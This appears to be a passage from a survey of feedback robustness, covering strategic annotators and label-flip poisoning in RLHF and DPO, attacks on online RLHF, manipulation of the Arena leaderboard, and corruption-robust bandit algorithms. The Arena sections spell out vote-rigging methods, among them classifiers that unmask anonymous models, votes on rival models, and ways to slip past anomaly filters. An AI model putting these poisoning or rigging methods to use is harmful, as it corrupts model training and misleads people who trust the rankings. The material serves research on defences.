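The proof treats training as an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting, implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same annotator or always choose between the same two options. Suppose ten annotators are choosing among several writing styles. Nine value a friendly style at 1 and a formal one at 0, while the tenth values the formal style at 1 and the friendly one at 0.99. The friendly style gives an average satisfaction of 0.999, but a method that always follows the tenth annotator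 picks the formal style, which gives an average of 0.1. Restricting the choice to two fixed styles can be just as bad, since everyone may want a third.

This is a worst case, and following one annotator does little harm when they all agree. Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a compromise that leaves annotators only a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates separately how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. If five annotators value brevity at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one claims 50 instead, the average rises from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for error in the estimates by choosing the model with the highest welfare under the least favourable values that fit the data.

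The most an annotator can gain by lying then shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. The chosen model approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, as long as each annotator makes enough comparisons. The proof assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently. This assumption would fail if, for example, shorter answers always contained less detail.

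The guarantee against lying also holds only if each annotator's comparisons cover the full range of things the model might do. Standard guarantees for RLHF require good data only on what the best model would do. Varied comparisons therefore help keep annotators honest, which is a reason to explore more. But the analysis assumes a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, a false answer can also change which questions come next, and an annotator could take that into account. Kleine Buening and colleagues point to earlier work by Hao and Duan on an online version, in which the system gives more weight over time to annotators who prove accurate.

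### Learning despite flipped labels

Other defences can be used regardless of why a label is wrong. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) give each comparison its own correction term and penalize large corrections, so that most stay at zero. A label that strongly contradicts what the reward model has learned from the others gets a large correction and loses much of its influence. They prove that this method recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The guarantee would not cover a constant 1% of dishonest labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) study the harder case in which an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the data.

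A false label on a common kind of comparison is easy to spot because it contradicts other labels, but one on an unusual pair of answers may have little to contradict it. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) address this by calculating how much damage a flipped label could do, rather than guessing which labels are false. In the simplified version of DPO that they analyse, flipping a label changes the direction of training by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are, so the developer can calculate it before training starts. If an attacker can flip at most K labels, the method removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, or gives such pairs less weight.

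Discarding the pairs whose answers differ most also removes honest information, and the error this can introduce grows with the share of pairs removed. In experiments on three public datasets, removing pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the pairs with the largest effect. The loss could be greater in a system that chooses its questions carefully. In the example from Asghari and colleagues, the most informative pair had two clearly different answers, and the least informative pair had two that meant the same. This defence may therefore discard many of the comparisons that exploration was meant to obtain.

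Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, calculate what flipped labels cost a learner that is still exploring. In each round, the learner tries something and a person compares the result with a fixed reference. An attacker sees the honest answer and may flip it. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, regret is at most

(d/κ)·√(K/α) + d·C/(κ·α).

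The symbols have these meanings:

- K is the number of rounds, each with one comparison.
- C is the largest number of answers the attacker can flip.
- d is the number of features that determine the reward. More features take longer to learn.
- κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. With the formula given earlier, the slope is 0.25 for equal rewards but only 0.045 when they differ by 3. Where the curve is flat, people's choices reveal little about how large the difference is.
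- α is the share of outcomes that the learner cares about, counting from the worst. At α = 1 it cares about the average of all outcomes, and at α = 0.2 about the average of the worst fifth.

The first term is the loss from learning with honest answers, and the second is the additional loss from flipped ones. The second term grows proportionally to C and exceeds the first when C is greater than √(αK). For 6,000 rounds, this threshold is roughly 77 flips if the learner optimizes for the average outcome and 35 if it optimizes for the worst fifth. These numbers are only a rough guide because the bound omits constants. A learner that concentrates on rare bad outcomes is more sensitive to false labels because a few flips can distort its estimate of those outcomes.

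Ni and Lai get this result by limiting the influence of unfamiliar comparisons. A comparison unlike earlier ones would normally move the reward estimate a long way, because little other evidence bears on it. Their algorithm reduces the weight of such a comparison before the answer arrives, which caps the effect of any single flip. It then widens its uncertainty range to allow for C flips and explores optimistically within that range.

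The algorithm was tested on a small artificial problem with two features and nine options. With 20 flips in 6,000 rounds and α = 0.2, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the type of attack. A version that allowed for flips but weighted every comparison equally had about twice the regret, between 5,367 and 5,505. A learner that ignored the possibility of flips sometimes had lower regret than the protected ones because it explored less. But its estimates became unreliable, and with 80 flips the true reward fell outside its stated range of error in every trial. The protected algorithm also needs an upper limit on C in advance, which a developer would have to guess.

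### Attacks on the choice of questions

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to an attack on uncertainty-based questioning. The learner it attacks keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the learner tries a new behaviour, it checks whether these functions agree on how the behaviour compares with a fixed reference. If they roughly agree, it uses their estimate; otherwise, it asks people for the comparison several times, averages their answers and stores the result.

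The attacker intercepts the answers, leaves those about the target behaviour alone, and replaces the rest with answers that fit a reward of zero. The target then looks best, just as a bad arm does when an attacker lowers the rewards of all the others. The learner needs fewer human labels because the number of questions doesn't grow with the amount of trial and error it needs, but this also limits how many answers the attacker has to change.

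The proposed defence raises the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many answers the attacker could change. The learner then keeps trying behaviours that false answers have made look bad, so extra exploration again serves as protection. If the assumed number of changed answers is zero, the algorithm works as usual.

This attacker corrupts the answers only after the learner has chosen its questions. No published attack appears to target the choice of questions by making a language model's reward estimates disagree about particular pairs, so that the system asks people to compare those pairs. The active learning experiments in the previous section suggest that such an attack might work, but they used image classifiers whose pool of unlabeled examples was open to outsiders.

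The system built by Asghari and colleagues would limit this attack because it collects only one comparison per prompt. A user who wrote a confusing prompt could affect which of the 120 pairs people see, but couldn't attract more labels. Asghari and colleagues suggest that future versions could also select the prompts expected to yield the most informative feedback. Users whose prompts entered that pool could then compete for labels by writing prompts on which the reward estimates keep disagreeing.

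Dishonest annotators might gain from efficient questioning even if they can't influence which answers are compared. With fewer labels collected, each false one makes up a larger share of the data: two hundred false labels are 0.1% of a dataset of 200,000 but 1% of one with 20,000. A false label also does more harm when the two answers are "positive" and "Neutral" than when they mean the same thing. But a false label may leave the reward estimates in disagreement. The system would then ask about similar pairs again, which would give honest annotators a chance to correct the error. No published experiment seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

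## Public arenas that sample new language models

People's votes also determine how finished language models rank. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. A developer can try to raise its rank by building a better model, but also by entering more models or influencing the votes.

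### From votes to scores

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the basic procedure. The site picks two models, sends both of them the visitor's prompt, and reveals their names only after the vote. Arena then calculates scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, the same formula that links rewards to preferences in RLHF. On Arena's scale, a model with score a beats a model with score b with probability

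1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another therefore wins 64% of the time. Arena fits the scores to all the votes together, so it can compare models that have never been paired in a vote.

The leading models have very similar scores. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in early September 2026 the top ten models scored between 1492 and 1507, and the twentieth scored 1482. At those scores, the leader would beat the twentieth model only about 54% of the time.

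Random error can easily exceed such gaps. If a model has n votes from battles against equally strong opponents, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and 3.5 points after 10,000.

### Which models get extra battles

Arena shows new models more often, which can reduce the error for them. Under the 30 April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments "such as increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". A later version drops this example but still allows adjustments.

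Showing new models more often is exploration. Leading models get extra battles mainly to improve the user experience, a reason Arena gave in a 2025 statement. The extra votes also help distinguish the top models, whose scores are closest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how this worked in practice. It combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

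In battles that Singh and colleagues collected from January to March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily rate was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. These peaks exaggerate the usual differences, but the totals were also uneven. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. A combined 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 8.9% went to another 41 models that were fully open-source.

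Arena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The two open categories in the published paper add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now largely agree on the share but disagree about whether the division is fair.

### The best of 27 variants

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. Meta could see how each one scored and choose which to release.

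If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ by chance, and the highest would on average be two standard errors above the true value. With 1,000 votes per variant, that is 22 points. A model with a true score of 1485 would place between 12th and 20th in the September 2026 ranking, but its highest-scoring variant would on average score 1507, level with the leader.

The table gives the expected overstatement in points when a developer reports only the best of several equally good variants.

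| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

This is a form of replication, but it gives a developer with 27 variants extra chances of a lucky score, rather than the extra showings that the seller with ten kettles gained from the uncertainty bonus.

Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants, although elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly six times the random error at 1,000 votes. Arena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, which seems a fair criticism of the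 100-point figure.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the real site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. But with a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, a gap of 12 is typical, and a developer allowed to keep the higher score still benefits from it.

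Real variants also differ in quality, and Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. If the variants' true quality varies as much as the random error, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is luck. Fresh votes gradually remove that half. In the example of 27 equal variants, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the winner's original 1,000 would reduce the overstatement from 22 points to about 7, and adding 9,000 would reduce it to about 2. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the advantage disappears if the public score uses only fresh votes.

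Fresh votes can't solve the problem when the copies are all public, because chance affects each copy's score in the public ranking separately. Hays and colleagues used Arena's scores from January 2026 to simulate developers who listed extra copies of a model. A single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more, and the gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models.

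They propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. A model's score then can't exceed that of any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies score 1490 and 1510. If the developer ranked the first copy higher, both end up with 1490. The developer gets 1510 only if it happened to rank the second copy higher before seeing the scores, so submitting an extra copy gives no advantage. Like H-UCB, this method requires only information about who owns each entry. A developer that misjudges its own models can lower the better one's score, so another version ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate the models.

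### What reweighting corrects

Arena weights some battles more than others when it calculates scores. Arena says that, as a result, "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

Suppose a new model wins 70% of its battles against weak opponents and 40% against strong ones. If Arena gives it strong opponents in 80% of its battles, it wins 46% overall. Counting each battle against a weak opponent four times as heavily raises this to 55%, the same as if it had faced equal numbers of each. With this weighting, unequal sampling doesn't favour or penalize a model on average, but a model with a tenth as many battles as another still has about three times the random error.

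Reweighting the battles within each test does not correct for choosing the best variant, because the developer chooses after Arena has calculated the scores. Each of the 27 scores may be unbiased, but the highest is biased upward because the developer picked it for being high.

Reweighting also does not affect what developers learn from the prompts. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to it, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

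To estimate the value of this data, they trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
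|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that the test used a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so it didn't show that a model would gain as much from human votes on the live site. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but that correlation compares models in general and doesn't show that a gain from training on Arena data would carry over in full. Still, a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 points on Arena's scale, and even a tenth of that would exceed the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

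Training on real users' questions can make a model more useful to people who ask similar ones, so the gain does not necessarily come from cheating. But the flat MMLU scores suggest that the improvement was specific to this kind of prompt. Developers with less data also have less opportunity to achieve it.

### Which rules have changed

Arena now states that every developer may test several variants before release, within the limits of its system. It also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

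In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for released models that had been through private testing, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until the model has enough fresh votes. Arena had originally planned to use such a label only when more than ten models were in private testing at once, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The adopted rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

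The leaderboard also shows a *rank spread*, the best and worst rank a model could have given the margins of error. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary single-model chats, 10% of which it turns into battles between two models. The extra votes reduce random error, but Arena had to correct them for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers.

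Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger rules that would require every private score to be published and strictly limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The April 2026 policy includes neither rule. A developer receives its private results and may withdraw a variant, so selection is still possible, though the label warns readers about it. The developer also gets conversation data from the tests to help improve its models.

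### Voting for a model you can recognize

Developers choose which models to enter, and anyone can vote. A dishonest voter on Arena has to work out which model wrote which answer but, unlike the users who promoted false claims through chatbot feedback, doesn't have to teach a model anything. Votes may now affect more than the main ranking. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that, since July 2026, the company has offered automatic rankings by reward models built from its users' preferences.

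In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well anonymity protects the ranking. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on which words the answers contained. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognized a target model more than 95% of the time.

They then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker sends prompts, votes for the target when the classifier recognizes it, and otherwise doesn't vote. The simulation assumed that the classifier was 95% accurate and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 prompts. The table shows the results for raising two models by four places.

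| | From 129th to 125th | From 5th to 1st |
|---|---|---|
| Votes the model already had | 2,443 | 47,703 |
| Attacker's votes | 381 | 3,127 |
| Attacker's prompts | 24,000 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because a given model appears in only about 1.5% of battles when all 129 have equal chances.

Models with few votes are easiest to move because each false vote makes up a larger share of their record. If both models had won half of their earlier battles, another 381 wins would raise the lower-ranked one by about 47 points and the higher-ranked one by about 3. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that models just below a cluster of close rivals were also especially easy to move.

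A promising new model can be vulnerable both because it has few votes and because the arena samples it more often. If it has 1,000 votes and has won half of its battles, 100 false wins raise its score by about 32 points, more than the gap between first and twentieth place in September 2026. Extra sampling speeds up the attack. An attacker needs about 6,500 prompts to get 100 chances to vote for the model at the usual sampling rate of 1.5%, but about 300 at a rate of 34%. The extra sampling also brings in genuine votes sooner, so the attacker has to act early or keep going.

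### Votes on other models

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who votes in every battle, including those where the target model doesn't appear. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote against a close rival of the target can help the target pass it. The attacker identifies both models in the battle, calculates how each possible vote would change the target's score relative to the model ranked one place above it, and casts the most helpful vote.

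Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes, covering 129 models. They count every battle the attacker takes part in, so their totals are comparable to the prompts in the previous table, not the votes. When the attacker knew all the models' identities, 20,000 battles raised the targets by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only on the target. The attack still raised the target by at least 5 places when the target appeared in none of the new battles. A harder test used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that sometimes made mistakes. In that test, the best method raised the targets by about 5 places on average, and voting only on the target raised them by about 2.

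All these attacks were simulated. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers, who said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

### Making an attack more expensive

Huang and colleagues estimate an attacker's cost as

(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier.

With no defences, only the last term matters, and they estimate it at about $440. Requiring a login raises the cost per account, and limiting each account's activity raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. For example, if each account were limited to 100 prompts, the attack on the model ranked 129th would need 240 accounts.

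An arena can also reject repeated prompts, so that the attacker has to train a new classifier for each one. Huang and colleagues estimate that this costs about $2.20 per prompt. At that price, the two attacks in the table would cost about $53,000 and $453,000. But Min and colleagues found that one classifier for all the models still worked on prompts it had not seen in training, which would avoid most of this expense. A developer promoting its own model may not need a classifier, since it can log the model's answers or hide a watermark in them.

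Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In the simulations, such tests caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would expose these attackers, because their votes would match its errors, but it would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues' best attack also became hard to detect when about 20% of its votes were normal, and it lost less than 15% of its effect.

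Min and colleagues also tried discarding surprising results. Their strictest filter removed a vote whenever the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning, yet attackers who voted in every battle still raised their target model six or seven places. The filter would do even less at the top of the leaderboard. None of the top twenty models in September 2026 had close to a 70% chance of beating another, so the filter would have removed no votes between them.

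A leaderboard can be manipulated without dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the language in which each model did best and added up to 10,000 battles in that language to a dataset of about 100,000. Adding battles with Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. The added votes matched real preferences, so a test for dishonest voting would not detect them. Giving each group of prompts equal total weight would limit the effect, but an attacker could use a less obvious grouping than language. The number of extra battles needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a similar change on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, might take about 500,000 extra battles.

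Developers can also change the ranking by entering models they don't expect to win. Real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a model may do much better against one opponent than its score predicts. If a developer adds copies of that opponent, the favourable match counts several times. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, ten copies of a well-chosen model moved another model from 19th place to 4th. Giving more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

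## Learning algorithms that tolerate corrupted feedback

Arena tries to remove dishonest votes before it calculates scores, but some will always get through. Designers of bandit algorithms instead accept that some feedback will be false and try to limit the damage it can do.

### The corruption budget

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the standard model, with click fraud and fake reviews as their main examples. Each round has four steps:

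1. The algorithm sets the probability with which it will pick each arm.
2. Every arm produces a genuine reward.
3. The adversary, who knows the probabilities, the genuine rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds, may change any of the rewards.
4. The algorithm picks an arm at random, using its probabilities, and receives that arm's reward, changed or not.

The *corruption budget*, C, limits the adversary's total interference, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round. When the rewards are clicks, a fake visit uses at most 1 unit of the budget, so C is roughly the number of fake visits. A fake visit counts even if the algorithm picks an arm whose reward the adversary left alone.

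Even a small corruption budget can do lasting harm to *active arm elimination*, a simple bandit algorithm. The algorithm tries the arms in turn and calculates a range for each arm's true average reward. When one arm's range lies entirely below another's, it drops the lower arm permanently. False feedback in the first few rounds can make it drop the best arm, and it then collects no more evidence about that arm that could reveal the mistake.

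UCB has a similar weakness. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform with two products, one that every customer would click on and one that half would. Customers look only at the product in first place. Fake users first click on nothing, then only on the worse product. Over a million visits, about 760 fake users are enough to make UCB almost certain to keep the worse product in first place for the remaining visits.

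If the designer knows the total corruption C, the algorithm can widen each arm's confidence interval by C/n, the most that corruption can move an average over n trials. The algorithm then keeps the best arm, but it takes longer to drop bad arms even when nobody is attacking.

### Slow layers that overrule fast ones

Lykouris and colleagues avoid much of this delay by running a fast and a slow copy of the elimination algorithm, each with its own records. If C is 1,000, each visit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to the slow copy. The adversary can't tell in advance which visits will go there, so on average only about 1 unit of corruption reaches it. This copy takes longer to learn, but its conclusions are reliable, so whenever it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too.

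The full algorithm doesn't need to know C. It runs about log₂ T layers, or 20 for a million visits, as follows:

1. For each visit, it chooses a layer at random. Layer 1 has a probability of about 1/2, layer 2 of 1/4, layer 3 of 1/8, and so on.
2. The chosen layer picks the arm it has tried least among those it hasn't dropped, and adds the result to its own records.
3. If the layer then drops an arm, all faster layers drop it as well.
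4. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the algorithm picks an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

With C at 1,000, layer 10 handles one visit in 1,024 and receives about 1 unit of corruption. Layers 1 to 9 may settle on a bad arm, but layer 10 eventually overrides them. This can take a long time because layer 10 handles only about 977 of a million visits, and until then the shop may show a bad product on almost every visit.

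Leaving out constants, average regret is at most the sum, over all inferior arms, of

(K·C + ln T) · ln(KT) / Δ,

where Δ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. The part with ln T is the cost of learning which arm is best, including an extra logarithm for running many layers. The part with K·C is the loss while the shop waits for a reliable layer. K appears because that layer divides its few visits among up to K arms, while a faster layer working from false data may show one bad arm every time.

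Golrezaei and colleagues adapted the layers to product rankings. In their version, slow layers also use some of the data from faster ones, which speeds up their learning. In simulations, this algorithm did better than a simpler one that was given the number of fake users in advance.

### Giving bad arms another chance

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, an algorithm that does without the layers and never drops an arm permanently. It works in periods called epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. After each epoch, it estimates how far each arm falls short of the best one, using only that epoch's results. In the next epoch, it tries each arm a number of times inversely proportional to the square of this estimated gap. An arm that seems 0.1 worse than the best therefore gets 25 times as many trials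 as one that seems 0.5 worse, and even the worst arm gets some.

Fake feedback therefore has only a temporary effect. It distorts the estimates from one epoch, which mainly affect the next one, and then new trials correct them. The adversary can attack again, but later epochs are longer, so it needs more corruption to distort the estimates as much. In an epoch of 100,000 visits, 1,000 units of corruption move an arm's average by only about 0.02.

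Average regret is now at most

K·C + the sum over inferior arms of ln²(KT)/Δ,

again leaving out constants. The first term is the loss due to corruption and the second is the cost of learning. The bound for the layered algorithm multiplies C by a logarithm and divides it by the gaps, whereas here the corruption term is simply added. This additive form has become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026).

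Gupta and colleagues also showed that BARBAR can actually lose K times C. If the adversary makes the best arm look worthless for a whole epoch, all the arms look equally good. The algorithm then gives every arm a full set of trials, which makes the next epoch about K times longer.

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, closed this loophole by fixing the length of each epoch in advance and giving any spare visits to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. This reduces the corruption term from K·C to C and leaves the learning term about the same.

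Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, reduced the learning term instead. They analysed SAMBA, an existing algorithm that adjusts its probabilities a little after each reward. Its regret is at most K·ln T/Δ + C/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap. However, each adjustment must stay below a limit that depends on this gap, which a shop wouldn't know.

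### What the bounds mean for one shop

Suppose a shop has ten products and a million visits, and the best product's click rate is 0.1 higher than each of the others'. The shop can lose at most 100,000 clicks, by never showing the best product. The table gives the bounds on lost clicks without their constants.

| Fake visits (C) | Lykouris and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Hu and Chen | Liu and colleagues |
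|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 23,400 | 21,100 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 1.5 million | 24,400 | 21,200 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 million | 33,400 | 22,100 | 11,400 |
| 10,000 | 145 million | 123,400 | 31,100 | 101,400 |

A bound above 100,000 guarantees nothing, so the layered algorithm's bound is useful only up to about five fake visits, and BARBAR's up to about 7,700. SAMBA's bound is the lowest up to about 2,200 fake visits, after which Hu and Chen's is lower. The bound for ordinary UCB without corruption is about 1,200, so the first three algorithms may perform much worse than UCB if the shop turns out to have no fake visits.

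The missing constants are large. With the constants from BARBAR's proof and a 5% risk of failure, the shop would show each product about 10,600 times in the first epoch. A gap of 0.1 is too small to change how often each product is shown until the fifth epoch, which the shop would not reach in a million visits, so it would show all ten products equally often throughout. A practical version would need much smaller constants, and the proof would not cover it. The table is therefore more useful for comparing how the bounds grow than for predicting losses.

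Better algorithms can't eliminate the dependence on C. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The algorithm can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

This limitation is serious when fake feedback is common. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) cites figures suggesting that about 16% of Yelp reviews and 10% of Amazon ratings are fake. If 10% of the shop's visits were fake, C would be 100,000, and a bound of C would allow the shop to lose every click it could lose. This kind of guarantee is useful only if the share of fake visits is smaller than the gap between the products' click rates.

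### Who moves first

These guarantees are compatible with the earlier finding that corruption growing only with log T can defeat any algorithm with logarithmic regret, because the two results assume a different order of moves. As Jun and colleagues noted, the adversary in the layered algorithm's model has to prepare changes for all the arms before the algorithm picks one, while the attacker in their own model makes its change after seeing the pick.

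Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, show how much it matters whether the attacker sees the learner's pick before corrupting the reward. In the kettle example, the attacker makes the familiar kettle look worse by subtracting 0.07 from its reward. An attacker who moves before the pick has to do this on every visit, because the shop might show that kettle on any of them. Over a million visits, this uses 70,000 units of corruption. An attacker who sees the pick subtracts 0.07 only when the shop shows the familiar kettle. If that happens 1,000 times, the total is 70 units.

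An attacker who sees the algorithm's pick before corrupting the reward can also defeat the protection of random choice. Some algorithms pick an arm 1% of the time and multiply its reward by 100 to make up for the missing observations. An attacker who must act before the pick misses most of the rounds in which the algorithm picks that arm. But Di and Gu (2026) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that an attacker who acts after the pick can wait for that arm, and each unit of corruption then shifts the estimate by 100.

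An algorithm can still defend itself against this attacker if it knows an upper limit on C. Wang and colleagues proved that elimination with widened ranges then has regret of order K·C plus the usual regret from learning. In the example shop, a limit of 1,000 gives about 11,200 lost clicks, ignoring constants. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker exceeds the assumed limit.

When the algorithm doesn't know C, their best additive bound is √(KT) + K·C², again ignoring logarithmic factors. For the example shop, this bound exceeds the greatest possible loss once C reaches about 100. Because this attacker needs less corruption to defeat algorithms with lower regret, making an algorithm harder to attack means accepting higher regret when there is no attack.

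Even the most efficient algorithms can resist some corruption. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that UCB tries every arm at least ln(T/2) times in T rounds, if T is large enough, whatever rewards between 0 and 1 it receives. With ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 13 times per arm. Corruption that grows more slowly than ln T therefore can't defeat UCB.

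Large catalogues need a different method because K·C grows with the number of products, K. Di and Gu study systems that predict rewards from d features, such as price and size. Their algorithm has regret of order √(dT·ln K) + d·C, leaving out logarithmic factors, even when the attacker moves second and the true rewards keep changing. With 10,000 products, ten features, a million visits and a C of 1,000, the two terms are about 9,600 and 10,000, whereas K·C would be 10 million. The algorithm must know C, and the reward must be a weighted sum of the features.

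Real attackers differ in what they can see before they act. Someone who sends a fake visitor to the shop acts before seeing which kettle the shop will show. The visitor may plan to click on the slow kettle and ignore the familiar one, but the visit uses up budget whichever kettle appears. Someone who can edit the click log acts after seeing which kettle was shown. A fake reviewer who can review any product at any time, like the attacker in Zeng and colleagues' model, fits neither description, because the shop's random choices don't determine which product gets the false review. Those choices may therefore offer little protection.

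### Checking some of the rewards

No algorithm can succeed on observed rewards alone if the attacker can change all of them. The attacker could set every reward to zero, leaving no information about which arm is best. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the algorithm check the true reward in a limited number of rounds.

One simple method checks every reward while it searches for the best arm. Once the chance of choosing the wrong arm is below 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds, it plays the chosen arm in all remaining rounds. It ignores feedback from those rounds, so an attacker who falsifies it cannot affect the algorithm's choices.

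The number of checks is of order ln T/Δ², summed over the inferior arms. Ignoring constants, this comes to about 12,400 checks for the example shop, or 1.2% of visits. Ten times as many visits would need only 17% more checks. Regret stays logarithmic however much the attacker changes, and Rangi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve this with checks that grow more slowly than ln T. A shop that stopped using feedback would miss real changes in quality, so it would have to repeat the search from time to time. Rangi and colleagues also offer a version of UCB that mixes checking with normal operation and needs a similar number of checks.

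Rangi and colleagues suggest obtaining true rewards through an audit or a secure connection. What this means in practice depends on the system:

- **A shop** could check whether a customer paid for a product and kept it. This is not foolproof, because a seller can refund a paid reviewer's purchase. Test purchases by the shop's own staff would be harder to fake but more expensive.
- **A video feed** could recruit a panel of viewers, confirm their identities and record what they watch. The panel would need to have similar tastes to the wider audience, or its feedback would be genuine but misleading.
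- **A labelling project** could have a trusted expert repeat some of the annotators' work. This works best when there is a correct answer. If annotators are reporting their own preferences, an expert can't tell whether they are being honest.

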